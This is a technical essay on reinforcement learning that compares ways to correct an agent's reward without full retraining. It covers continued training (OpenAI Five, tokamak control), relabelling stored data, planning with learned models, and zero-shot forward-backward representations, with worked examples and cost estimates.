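The best-documented large case of continued training is OpenAI Five, an agent that trained on the team game Dota 2 for ten months in 2018 and 2019 and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its developers kept training it while the game and their own code changed. Instead of restarting, they adapted the trained network to each change and continued training, a process they call surgery. They did this about once every two weeks and more than twenty times in all, not counting failed attempts.

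Most surgeries added observations, such as the time until certain creatures appear. The team set the weights on each new input to zero, so the altered network at first chose the same actions as before, then learned to use the input with further training. But when the team suddenly gave the agent control of a new action, buying a dead hero back into the game, the agent used it badly, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which both sides made this mistake. The team then phased such changes in gradually, starting from 0% of training games.

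Berner and colleagues wrote OpenAI Five's reward once at the start and made only minor tweaks when new versions of the game came out. Their list of major changes has 15 dated entries after the start of training. These cover new game versions, observations, items and actions and a larger network, but no reward changes, though the list omits small adjustments to reward weights. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that a policy can survive changes to its inputs and environment, but weaker evidence about correcting a faulty reward.

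A side experiment comes closer to a reward correction. The team took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (how far ahead rewards still count) and resumed its training with longer horizons. Its win rate rose, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The agent's skills therefore carried over when the team changed what it was maximizing. But a longer horizon mostly refines play that was already good, unlike a fall penalty, which makes the old behaviour wrong.

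To measure how much surgery had saved, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days by the championship match. Both compute figures count only the updates to the networks, which made up roughly 30% of spending. The team estimated that twenty restarts of two months each would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40, but said they would probably have made fewer changes in that case.

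Twenty restarts would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, about four times what OpenAI Five used. The earlier formula for continued training, T + kt, gives a rough estimate of the compute per change. With T = 150 for a fresh run, k = 20 changes and a total of 770, t is 31, or about a fifth of a fresh run. This probably overestimates the compute a correction needs, since much of the training between surgeries made the agent stronger rather than helping it recover from the last change.

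Continuing to train an old policy may also limit its final skill. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games with a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Berner and colleagues do not explain why, and the comparison is not quite fair, because Rerun used settings that the team had found by trial and error during the first run. Still, a designer might do best to continue training while the reward keeps changing and then restart once at the end, which for OpenAI Five added about 20% to the compute.

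### A stricter reward for a tokamak

A tokamak is a machine for fusion research that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) train policies in simulation to set the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. Each of those steps takes about two seconds to simulate, so one simulated second takes about five hours, even with many copies running in parallel. Training takes days to weeks. Premise 2 would matter a great deal here if every new reward needed a new training run.

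One of their experiments closely resembles a reward correction. The policy had to bring together two X-points, places where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out, and the researchers wanted it to position them more precisely. They made the position reward stricter and compared four ways of training, with five runs of each.

| Training | X-point error | Plasma shape error | Plasma current error |
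|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward | 0.67 cm | 1.12 cm | 0.85% |
| Old reward, then more of the same | 0.54 cm | 0.72 cm | 0.50% |
| Old reward, then the stricter one | 0.29 cm | 0.85 cm | 0.72% |
| Stricter reward from scratch | 1.20 cm | 4.54 cm | 6.14% |

Continued training on the stricter reward cut the X-point error by 57%, and extra training on the old reward explains only part of that reduction. Training on the stricter reward from scratch failed because the reward is close to zero until the policy is nearly right, so a new policy has little to learn from. Continuing from the old policy therefore saved time and also reached a policy that training from scratch did not reliably find. On the real tokamak, a policy trained for X-point accuracy had roughly half the error of an earlier policy, but it lost control of the plasma after 0.58 seconds.

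The result was reversed on a simpler task, in which the plasma starts in the desired shape and only has to stay there. Agents trained from scratch on a strict reward had a shape error of 0.20 cm, compared with 0.49 cm for agents whose reward tightened gradually and 0.57 cm for agents trained on the default reward. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the value function could not adapt quickly enough to the changing reward. They had also left the old rewards on the stored transitions, which would have slowed its learning further.

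They then changed the target instead of the strictness. Starting with a policy for one complicated sequence of plasma shapes, they set a different plasma current or a lower position as the new target. They first ran the old policy unchanged, then compared training it further with training from scratch, using three runs of each.

| New target | Old policy's reward, out of 100 | Further training, compared with a fresh start |
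|---|---|---|
| Current 10 kA stronger | 94.7 | Faster |
| Current 20 kA stronger | 89.9 | Faster |
| Current 50 kA weaker | 76.7 | Faster, by a smaller margin |
| Plasma 2 cm lower | 97.3 | Much faster |
| Plasma 10 cm lower | 84.7 | Faster in two runs out of three |
| Plasma 20 cm lower | 33.5 | Apparently worse |

In these six cases, the old policy's score under the new reward was a fair guide to whether continuing would help, and measuring it takes little compute. The score won't always be a good guide. Galloping earns −0.2 per step under the walking robot's final reward, when 0.7 is possible, yet a policy that gallops is surely closer to trotting than one with random weights. The tokamak policies, unlike the robot's, also receive the target as an input, so they can partly adjust to a new one without any training.

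### How much of the old policy to keep

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, describe an automated reward search like Eureka's, except that each new policy starts from a mixture of old and random weights:

θ_new = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_random

The new policy is a copy of the best earlier one when α = 1 and starts from scratch when α = 0. A language model writes six rewards in each of five rounds. From the second round on, the method trains for 200 epochs with each of 12 values of α for every reward, then continues with the most promising. The table gives the average score and standard deviation on three simulated tasks.

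| Starting weights | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.3 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 0.6 | 9.6 ± 2.2 |
| Half old, half random | 11.0 ± 0.7 | 8.1 ± 1.5 | 15.9 ± 2.3 |
| All old | 11.1 ± 1.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 21.6 ± 5.1 |
| Best mixture found by search | 12.1 ± 0.6 | 9.1 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 2.8 |

Copying the whole policy worked well for the hand, but for the humanoid the results varied widely and their average was lower than when training started from random weights. An even mixture of copied and random weights had a higher average than random weights alone on all three tasks, without any tuning of α.

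Over six tasks, the full method scored 95% higher than Eureka, on a scale set by the results of human-written rewards, and used 89% as much training data. The reduction in data is small because the search for α takes up about 70% of all epochs, according to the training schedule in the appendix. A smaller version used 56% as much data as Eureka, roughly matched it on Ant and Humanoid, and beat it on the hand task. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than in the invented example earlier, where each correction took a tenth of a run.

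Longer training may also explain part of the gain in score. A policy that passes from round to round accumulates the training of every round, while Eureka trains a new policy from scratch each round. Huang and colleagues did not test a fresh policy with the same total amount of training on the final reward.

### When the old policy gets in the way

A network that trains for a long time can gradually become worse at adapting to new information, which *AltNet* (2025) calls plasticity loss. Nobody has identified the precise cause, so researchers usually infer the problem from poor performance. One family of remedies constrains or perturbs the weights, much as mixing in random weights does. The other periodically resets part or all of the network. After a reset, an agent with a replay buffer still has its data and can relearn from them.

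Remedies for plasticity loss do not always help. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests them on simulated robots with noisy observations. Resets improved the final performance of soft actor-critic, a common online algorithm, on two harder tasks but not on an easier running task, and their advantage grew with the noise. Adding noise is different from changing the reward, so these results are only indirect evidence about correcting a reward. Plasticity loss might also explain why OpenAI Five levelled off, but the Dota 2 paper did not test for it.

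An old policy can also fail because it never tries the behaviour that the new reward favours. Ramaswamy and Senanayake (2024), in *Towards Adapting Reinforcement Learning Agents to New Tasks*, show this on a grid of nine cells. The agent received a reward of 20 for reaching the green cell and −20 for reaching the red cell. After it had learned accurate values along its route, they swapped the two rewards and trained it further. When the agent always took the action it rated highest, its success rate on the new task was 0% after 20,000 episodes. It reached 100% after 9,390 episodes when it acted randomly, and after 4,670 when it alternated random actions with its own choices.

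This is probably because the agent had learned to expect −20 from the red cell. It soon learned that the green cell was now bad, but the penalty for wandering was only 1 per step, so it had no reason to enter the red cell and discover the new reward. An untrained agent has no such expectation. On the original task, agents that started from scratch and took the actions they rated highest reached 86%. The grid is tiny and the swap is about as harsh as a reward change can be, so these numbers are a poor guide to results with robots.

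The same thing could happen to the galloping robot in a milder form. Small random changes to a gallop mostly produce other gallops, and the gaits between a gallop and a trot may be worse than both. Many algorithms also make the policy's actions less random as training goes on, as the one in the tokamak work did, so a designer who continues from a finished policy may have to increase the randomness again, at least for a while.

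Some projects avoid these problems by using low-compute training runs only to choose the reward. In the Gran Turismo work, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained the final agent from random weights and without the earlier agents' data. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a similar procedure, with a short test run after each revision and one full run at the end. With k corrections, such a project needs one full run and k + 1 short ones.

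The final run can still go wrong, as fresh training on the stricter tokamak reward did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on rewards their method had repaired, and most of the repairs still worked. In a task on controlling blood glucose, however, the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than in the repair runs. They advise keeping the final run to the same length as the repair runs, which limits how much training a designer can save by shortening the repair runs.

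### Putting the corrected reward on old data

Relabelling keeps the data and discards the policy. The agent takes no more steps in the environment, which is useful for a physical robot. How well this works depends on whether the stored data contain behaviour that scores well under the new reward.

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this with a procedure called ExORL. An agent first explores with no task reward, guided by a measure of novelty or variety, and stores a million transitions. The researchers then label these with a task reward and train a policy on them for 500,000 gradient steps. One dataset from a simulated two-legged walker yielded policies that were nearly perfect at standing and walking, but further from optimal at running. Plain TD3 usually did better than algorithms built for offline training, probably because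 varied data leave fewer actions whose value the agent has to guess.

Data from training on a single reward transferred much less well than exploratory data. The researchers took the replay buffer of an agent that had learned to stand and relabelled it with rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping. Policies trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher on average over the four tasks than policies trained on this buffer. The lunging robot's data may transfer poorly too, because it comes from an agent rewarded for speed. But adding a fall penalty changes the task less than going from standing to flipping, so the lunging data may be more useful than these results suggest.

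A modest amount of exploration may be enough. When Yarats and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data, keeping the total at a million transitions, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. Adding a novelty bonus to the original reward during data collection was less reliable. The resulting data was good enough for switching from standing to walking, but not from running forwards to running backwards. Exploration can also go to the wrong places. With a simulated robot arm, the exploration methods moved the arm out of the area where the task took place, and purely random actions gave better data than any of them.

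ExORL collects data once and reuses it for every reward, but it trains a new policy from scratch for each one. A project that corrects its reward 20 times needs 21 policies. At a million environment steps each, training them all online would take 21 million steps, while ExORL takes one million. ExORL still needs 10.5 million gradient steps, or 500,000 for each policy. A designer can also relabel the buffer with the corrected reward and then train the old policy further instead of starting again. *LaRes* describes a related method that shares one buffer of experience across a reward search, in which a language model revises the rewards.

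### Planning with a learned model

Training a model of the environment, often called a world model, requires transitions but no task reward, so the same model can be reused after every correction to the reward. To choose an action, a planner generates many action sequences, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and adds up the corrected reward along the way. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total, observes the new state and plans again.

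The designer of the walking robot would only have to replace the formula that scores the predicted states, because no policy or Q-function has been trained on the old reward. The new formula would give a lower score to a lunge predicted to end with the torso on the floor, and the planner would choose another action at the next step.

Planning with a learned model moves computation from training to acting. Suppose the planner compares 500 sequences, each 20 steps or one second long. It makes 10,000 predictions for each action and 200,000 for each second of walking, whereas a trained policy evaluates one network per action. Producing ten full episodes for the designer to watch takes 100 million predictions, and a robot that walks all day requires about 17 billion. How long this takes depends on the model and the hardware. Planning therefore suits a period of frequent corrections better than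 years of use, and the designer can train an ordinary policy once the reward stops changing.

Some controllers have no time to plan. The tokamak policy must output new voltages every 0.1 milliseconds, and Tracey and colleagues had to keep its network small to meet that deadline.

A planner also accounts only for what happens within the period it predicts. One second is long enough to include a fall but not a battery running flat after an hour. The usual fix is to add a learned estimate of the return beyond the last predicted step, but that estimate, like a Q-network, becomes outdated when the reward changes. The model can also be wrong, especially about movements that are rare in its training data, and a planner that searches for high scores will tend to find errors that raise the predicted score. Training a policy on the model's predictions takes no new environment steps, and the policy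 needs less compute to choose each action than a planner does, but each correction to the reward then requires another round of training.

### Which costs each route removes

| Cost of one correction | Continued training | Relabelling | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Often fewer than a fresh run, if the change is small | None, if the data cover the new behaviour | None, if the model covers the new behaviour |
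| Compute for training | Often less than a fresh run | A full offline run | None |
| Compute for acting | Very little | Very little | A search at every step |
| Reward labels | One for each new transition | One for each stored transition | One for each predicted step |
| Waiting time | Shorter than a fresh run, if the change is small | A full offline run | Almost none |
| Judging the behaviour | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

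When people have to supply the reward labels, none of the three methods is practical without a model trained to predict their judgements.

A zero-shot agent can therefore save compute and waiting time compared with relabelling, but its main advantage over a planner is that it avoids a search at every step. The comparison with continued training is the hardest to judge, because a small correction to the reward may need very little further training, while a large one can take longer than training from scratch.

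## How one pretrained model produces a policy for a new reward

A zero-shot agent avoids a planner's search because it has learned to predict how often each of many policies will visit each state from now on, rather than the next state. Multiplying those predictions by a reward gives the value of every action, and Premise 3 depends on this multiplication.

### Counting future visits

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, test their theory in a three-state environment small enough to work through by hand. The agent starts in s0, where it can stay or move to s1 or s2. It can never leave s1 or s2. In the invented example below, the discount factor is 0.9 and each reward depends on the state the agent reaches next.

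The successor representation M of a policy is a table of discounted future visits. The entry M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A visit at the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. An agent that moves to s1 stays there forever, so its count for s1 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

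To get the value of an action, multiply each state's count by its reward and add up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), or Q = Mr for short.

M depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so correcting the reward changes only r. Suppose the rewards for s0, s1 and s2 start as (0, 1, 0.5). The designer then finds that s1 is harmful and changes the rewards to (0, −1, 0.5). Later the designer decides to reward waiting in s0, so the rewards become (1, −1, 0.5).

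| Behaviour from s0 | Visits to s0, s1, s2 | Value at first | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to s1 | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Move to s2 | 0, 0, 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay once, then move to s1 | 1, 9, 0 | 9 | −9 | −8 |
| Stay once, then move to s2 | 1, 0, 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Stay forever | 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best behaviour is to move to s1 under the first reward, to move to s2 after one correction, and to stay put after two. After every correction, the designer can reuse the counts for the two moves, because the agent has no choices left once it has moved. But the counts for staying depend on what the agent does next. Staying once is worth 9 under the first reward if the agent then moves to s1, and 4.5 after the first correction if it then moves to s2.

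Suppose the designer has stored counts only for the original policy, which always moves to s1. After the first correction, the values computed from these counts are −10 for moving to s1, 5 for moving to s2 and −9 for staying. The agent correctly moves to s2, although its value for staying is wrong. After the second correction, the computed value for staying is −8, because the original policy moves to s1 afterwards. The agent again moves to s2 and earns 5, when it could have earned 10 by staying. To respond well to every correction, it needs counts for many policies, including some that are not optimal for any reward specified so far.

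### From states to features

Ant's state consists of 105 continuous numbers, so a table with an entry for every state is impossible. Successor features replace the states with a short list of features, φ. The successor features of a policy, ψ, are the discounted sums of those features over the future:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

where φ₁ holds the features at the next step, φ₂ those at the step after, and so on. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ·w, then the value of an action is the same weighted sum of its successor features, Q = ψ·w.

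All the walking robot's rewards can be written as weighted sums of three features: its forward speed, whether its torso is on the floor, and its squared torques. The designer's three rewards have the weights (1, 0, 0), (1, −2, 0) and (1, −2, −0.5). With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that keeps lunging has successor features of about (150, 40, 200), so its value under the final reward is about 150 − 2 × 40 − 0.5 × 200 = −30. A robot that trots has successor features of about (100, 0, 60) and a value of about 70.

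A designer who has stored the successor features of several policies can therefore score all the policies again after each correction. The agent can also combine the policies by taking, in every state, the action with the highest value under any of them, a rule called generalised policy improvement. If the successor features are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as the best stored one. It may not be much better, and a robot that has stored only lunging and galloping is unlikely to discover trotting this way.

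### A family of policies and the regression for z

Universal successor features remove the need to store policies one by one. A single network, ψ(s, a, z), predicts the successor features of a whole family of policies, and the task vector z selects one of them:

π_z(s) = the action a with the highest ψ(s, a, z)·z

In this formula, z is both an input specifying which policy's future the network should predict and the set of weights used to score that future. Throughout pretraining, the algorithm repeatedly draws a random z and trains the network and its policy using φ·z as a made-up reward.

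When the designer supplies a real reward, the agent has to find the z that fits it best. This is an ordinary linear regression of the reward on the features, over states from the dataset:

z = the vector that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s)·z)²

The solution is z = C⁻¹b, where b is the average of r(s)φ(s) and C is the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, which measures how the features overlap. Multiplying by C⁻¹ keeps the regression from double-counting information that features share. The agent then follows π_z, and no network weights change.

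This policy is optimal if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features and the network is exact. Touati and colleagues sketch the proof. The regression recovers the true weights, so ψ(s, a, z)·z is the Q-function of π_z for the designer's reward. By definition, π_z always takes the action with the highest value under this Q-function, and any policy that does this with its own Q-function is optimal.

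Most rewards do not fit the features exactly, so the regression finds the closest reward that does, and the agent returns the best policy for that one. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that this is, on average, the best possible use of a given set of features if the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other. Real rewards seldom meet this condition. A fall penalty, for instance, is the same in every state where the torso touches the floor.

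### Forward-backward representations

Successor features leave open where φ should come from. A designer who knew in advance that speed, falls and torques would matter could write those features down, but pretraining is meant to work for corrections that nobody has foreseen. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that learns the features and the predictions together. It approximates the successor representation of every policy in the family by a product of two learned functions:

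M(s, a, s′) for policy π_z ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

F, the forward function, describes where the agent is likely to go from its current state. B, the backward function, describes how the agent can reach a given state. Each returns a list of d numbers, with d = 50 in most of the later experiments by Touati and colleagues. The last factor, ρ(s′), is the fraction of the dataset made up of state s′.

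Putting this product into Q = Mr gives Q = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′). The sum is just the average of r(s)B(s) over the dataset, and this average is the task vector:

z = average of r(s)B(s)

The policy again takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The formula for z is the same as in the regression, except for the factor C⁻¹. Ollivier prefers to keep that factor because z then does not depend on which states the designer uses to compute it, if the reward fits the features exactly.

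The three-state environment has an exact solution with d = 3. Suppose each state makes up a third of the data, and let B(s0) = (1, 0, 0), B(s1) = (0, 1, 0) and B(s2) = (0, 0, 1). Then F is three times the visit counts in the table, so F for moving to s1 is (0, 30, 0) and F for moving to s2 is (0, 0, 30).

- For the first reward, z = (0, 1/3, 1/6). Moving to s1 is worth 30 × 1/3 = 10 and moving to s2 is worth 30 × 1/6 = 5. F for staying is (3, 27, 0), because this policy moves to s1 next, and the value is 9.
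- After one correction, z = (0, −1/3, 1/6). The moves are worth −10 and 5. F for staying has changed to (3, 0, 27), because the policy for this z moves to s2, and the value is 4.5.
- After two corrections, z = (1/3, −1/3, 1/6). F for staying is now (30, 0, 0) and the value is 10.

The designer only has to compute a new z each time, because F learned to describe all three policies during pretraining.

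Because z is an average, a correction can be added to it. To penalise falls, the designer adds the average of penalty × B(s) to the old z, and states without a penalty contribute nothing. Touati and Ollivier did something similar in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. After training, they set z to B for the target position minus a multiple of B for each forbidden position. The agents reached the targets and avoided the forbidden positions, although the Ms. Pacman agent took a longer path because a monster appeared on the best route. These were single illustrations, but they are close in form to a reward correction. The energy penalty depends on the robot's action, so B must take the action as an input as well as the state, as it did in the original version of the method.

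### What the training loss does

The training data are transitions with no rewards attached. FB learns from them through a rule that all visit counts obey: the visits from the current state are one visit to the next state plus the discounted visits from there. In the example, staying once and then moving to s1 gives (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 10, 0) = (1, 9, 0). The loss measures how far F and B are from obeying this rule. Apart from a constant, it is

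average of [F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(s_next, a_next, z)·B̄(s′)]² − 2 × average of F(s, a, z)·B(s_next)

The agent took action a in state s and reached s_next. The state s′ is drawn from the dataset independently of that transition, z is drawn at random, and a_next is the action π_z would take in s_next. F̄ and B̄ are copies of the two networks, updated slowly to keep the training target from changing too quickly.

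The squared term makes predictions consistent over time. For any state s′, the predicted visits from s should be γ times the predicted visits from s_next. On its own, this term would be smallest if F and B were zero everywhere. The second term prevents this by lowering the loss when the networks give a high prediction for the state the agent reached. The square keeps the predictions from growing without limit. When φ is also learned, successor features need a separate rule for choosing φ, because φ = 0 and ψ = 0 fit each other perfectly and nothing else rules that solution out.

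Neither term contains a task reward, and neither requires knowing ρ, since the algorithm only has to draw states from the dataset. It can pair every transition in a batch with the states from all the others, so the batches of 1,024 that Touati and colleagues used supply about a million pairs per gradient step.

Training also uses an extra loss to keep the entries of B uncorrelated and on a common scale. Without it, F could grow while B shrank, leaving their product unchanged. A policy network learns to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, since a robot with continuous torques cannot try every action. Half of the random task vectors used in training are random directions, and the other half are B(s) for a state s from the dataset, which corresponds to the task of reaching that state.

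### When the returned policy is optimal

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B reproduce the visit counts exactly for every z, then the policy for z = average of r(s)B(s) is optimal for any bounded reward. The proof is the same as for successor features, except that the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand. The theorem has several conditions:

- The dataset must cover every state that the policies can reach. A robot whose data contain no trotting does not meet this condition if trotting passes through states that the data lack.
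- The designer must average r(s)B(s) over the same mix of states as in pretraining, or correct for the difference.
- The vectors must be long enough. An exact solution always exists in a finite environment if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. The three-state environment has nine such pairs, although three numbers were enough because its rewards depend only on the state.

With continuous states, no finite d gives an exact solution in general, so the agent will be unable to optimize some corrected rewards exactly. The theorem also has a version for approximate solutions. If the average error in F·B is at most ε from every starting state and action, the policy's return is within 3ε × max|r| / (1 − γ) of the best possible. Since no policy's return can exceed max|r| / (1 − γ), the loss is at most a fraction 3ε of that maximum.

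This is a demanding standard. With γ = 0.99, the correct values of F·B average 100, so an average error of one part in 10,000 gives ε = 0.01 and guarantees only that the policy loses no more than 3% of the maximum. Policies often do much better than such worst-case bounds. The designer can't determine ε from the training loss, because the loss leaves out an unknown constant, and so has to test the returned policies to find out how good they are.

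### Other ways to build the task vector

Laplacian features are a common choice for successor features. Training makes the features φ change as little as possible from one state to the next while keeping them distinct. A few well-chosen features can be enough. Touati and colleagues show that on a ring of n states, where the agent moves left or right, it can reach any state optimally with two features, a sine and a cosine of the position, whereas using one feature per state would require n.

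HILP, short for Hilbert representations, arranges states in a space where the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. Each z is a direction in that space, and pretraining rewards the agent for moving in that direction. Proto successor measures use the fact that every policy's visit counts are a weighted sum of the same basis functions, plus a fixed term. Given a new reward, the method searches for the weights that give the highest reward without implying negative visit counts.

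Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, replace the linear formula for z with a transformer encoder that compresses a sample of states and their rewards into z. A second network predicts the rewards of other states from z alone, so z must capture the reward function and not just the sample. They train both networks on an even mixture of three kinds of random reward: reaching a single state, a linear function of the state, and a small neural network with random weights. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy that takes z as an input. How well the policy performs on a corrected reward probably depends on how closely that reward resembles the kinds used in training.

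Di Ventura and colleagues divide these methods into direct ones, which learn the value of each action for a given reward, and compositional ones, which learn a component such as visit counts and combine it with the reward later. They also classify the methods by whether pretraining uses made-up rewards.

| Method | Type | Made-up rewards in pretraining | How it gets a policy for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
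| Successor features of stored policies | Compositional | No | Regression, then a comparison of the stored policies |
| Universal successor features, including Laplacian | Compositional | Yes | Regression |
| Forward-backward | Compositional | Yes | Average of r(s)B(s) |
| Proto successor measures, with discrete actions | Compositional | No | Constrained search |
| HILP | Direct | Yes | Regression |
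| Functional reward encodings | Direct | Yes | Encoder network |

Most of the methods therefore train on rewards, but not on the designer's. FB is one of them because each random z stands for a reward, even though no reward appears in its loss. Only the methods that use no rewards at all have to search through policies after pretraining to find the optimal one. The others do this search during pretraining, by training one policy for each z.

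The same authors compared the errors of three compositional methods in a grid of 104 states, where they could calculate every error exactly. FB had no error from fitting the reward to fixed features but more error from other sources, and all three methods had similar total error. The test was small, but it suggests that learning the features jointly moves the difficulty to another part of the problem rather than removing it.

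### Why pretraining is harder than learning one task

An ordinary Q-function holds one number for each state and action, for one reward. F holds d numbers for each state, action and z, and together with B it has to predict visits to every other state. It also has to capture more than a planner's model, which predicts only one step ahead and does not depend on the policy. Touati and colleagues found that features such as φ were easy to train, but that F or ψ and the policies that go with them were hard to learn.

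Part of the reason is that F and the policies depend on each other. F has to predict the visits of π_z, but π_z is the policy that scores highest under F, so every update to F can change what F has to predict. Ordinary Q-learning has a similar loop, but in its basic form each full round of updates is guaranteed to shrink the largest error to at most the discount factor times its previous size. Zheng and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not hold for FB. This rules out the usual argument for convergence, but it does not show that FB must fail.

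In the three-state environment, a small change in reward can require a large change in F, even though a Q-function barely has to change. Suppose s1 gives a reward of 1 and s2 gives 0.99. If the reward for s2 rises to 1.01, the best value from s0 only rises from 10 to 10.1. But the best policy switches from s1 to s2, and the visit counts for staying once change from (1, 9, 0) to (1, 0, 9). A small error in F can cause the same switch during training.

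Zheng and colleagues trained FB in this environment for 100,000 gradient steps, using exact visit counts so that sampling noise could not cause any failure. FB's errors levelled off above zero. The failure was mild, because the policies were close to optimal, but the environment has only three states and a person can solve it on paper.

Their remedy, one-step FB, learns the visit counts of only the policy that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input, so the loop disappears, and in the same environment the errors fell to almost nothing within 40,000 steps. The agent still computes z from the reward and takes the action with the highest F·z. This improves on the data-collecting policy by one step, but F·z scores each action as if the agent would return to that policy afterwards.

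That assumption causes the same mistake as storing counts for only one policy. If the data come from random actions, the visit counts for staying in s0 are about (1.4, 4.3, 4.3). After the designer's second correction, one-step FB assigns a value of −0.7 to staying and 5 to moving to s2, so it moves to s2 and misses the 10 it could have earned by staying. One-step FB nevertheless did better than FB on average in benchmark tests by Zheng and colleagues. At least with current training methods, a method can do better by learning an easier problem accurately than by learning the right problem badly.

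## What it costs to give a pretrained agent the corrected reward

For a zero-shot agent, q, the resources needed to get a policy for one reward, includes very little compute and usually no environment steps. Labeling the rewards can take anywhere from no human work to weeks of it, depending on whether a formula or a person supplies the labels.

### The arithmetic of a query

Suppose the designer has n labelled states and the task vector has d entries. The simplest FB formula, the average of r(s)B(s), takes n × d multiplications. The regression also needs the matrix C of feature overlaps, which takes n × d² multiplications to build, and solving for z takes roughly d³/3 more. In most of the tests by Touati and colleagues, n was 10,000 and d was 50, so the average takes half a million multiplications and the regression about 25 million.

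A correction changes the rewards but not B(s) or C, which depend only on the states. A designer who has stored B(s) and C can therefore skip most of this work. Each new reward then takes n × d + d² multiplications, again about half a million.

A query takes little compute even for a much larger agent that stores no values of B. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) pretrained an agent for a simulated humanoid with a version of FB that also imitates recorded human motion. Each query uses 100,000 labelled states, with d = 256. Judging by the network sizes, computing B for all those states takes about 16 billion multiplications, fewer than a single gradient step of TD3 in the same study. TD3 took 3 million gradient steps and 30 million environment steps for each reward.

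The designer can also use slightly more compute to get a better task vector by refining the regression's result, as Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) did in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*.

### Twelve seconds against half an hour

Tirinzoni and colleagues also timed a query. Most of the time went to evaluating the new reward formula on 100,000 stored states, which took about 7 seconds. Inferring z took 3 seconds, and running the policy for one episode of 300 steps, or 10 seconds of simulated movement, took 2.

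They compared this with two planners, MPPI and Diffuser. MPPI tries out many action sequences, in this test using a perfect copy of the simulator, and needed at least 30 minutes per episode. Diffuser generates whole trajectories with a diffusion model and steers them towards high reward, and it took about 5 hours. The researchers warn that these times depend on the implementations. A faster simulator would surely help, but MPPI would have to run about 150 times as fast to match the 12 seconds.

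The gap widens with each episode because only the planners have to search again. Producing ten episodes for the designer to watch would take the zero-shot agent about 30 seconds, MPPI at least 5 hours and Diffuser about 50 hours. MPPI earned somewhat more reward, but only with the perfect simulator, and it did poorly on every task with a learned model.

The humanoid agent also adds a weight to the plain average, multiplying each state's reward r by exp(10r). Since r lies between 0 and 1, a state with a reward of 1 counts about 300 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that this worked better than ordinary regression. With this weighting, however, the designer can't add a penalty's own task vector to the old z, and has to recompute z from the complete corrected reward.

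### When a person has to supply the labels

Touati and colleagues distinguish rewards that the designer gives as an explicit function, such as the fall penalty, from rewards that the agent sees only through samples. They call only the first case truly zero-shot.

A penalty on movements that would frighten a bystander might require a person to look at an image of each state and type a number. At three seconds per state, 10,000 labels take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and the 100,000 used for the humanoid would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Computing z then takes a few seconds. If the designer later decides that the person judged by the wrong standard, someone has to label the states again.

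A person could label a smaller sample and train a network to predict the rest, but the same network could supply rewards for continued training or for a planner, so the zero-shot agent would not need fewer labels than those methods. People can also compare behaviours instead of scoring states. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) adapts FB to learn a task from preferences alone, with a standard budget of 2,000 pairs. At ten seconds per comparison, labelling them would take more than five and a half hours.

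In principle, far fewer labels could be enough. A task vector with 50 entries has 50 unknowns, so 50 well-chosen states determine it if the reward fits the features exactly and the labels contain no errors. Real rewards and human labels don't meet these conditions, but most of the 10,000 labels are probably still redundant, and choosing the states carefully could save a lot of labeling.

### Finding the task by acting

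Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, let the agent choose the states by acting. Their method, OpTI-BFM, starts with no labels. After every step, the agent receives a reward for the state it is in and updates its estimate of the task vector, ẑ. It also keeps a matrix V that records which features it has already seen:

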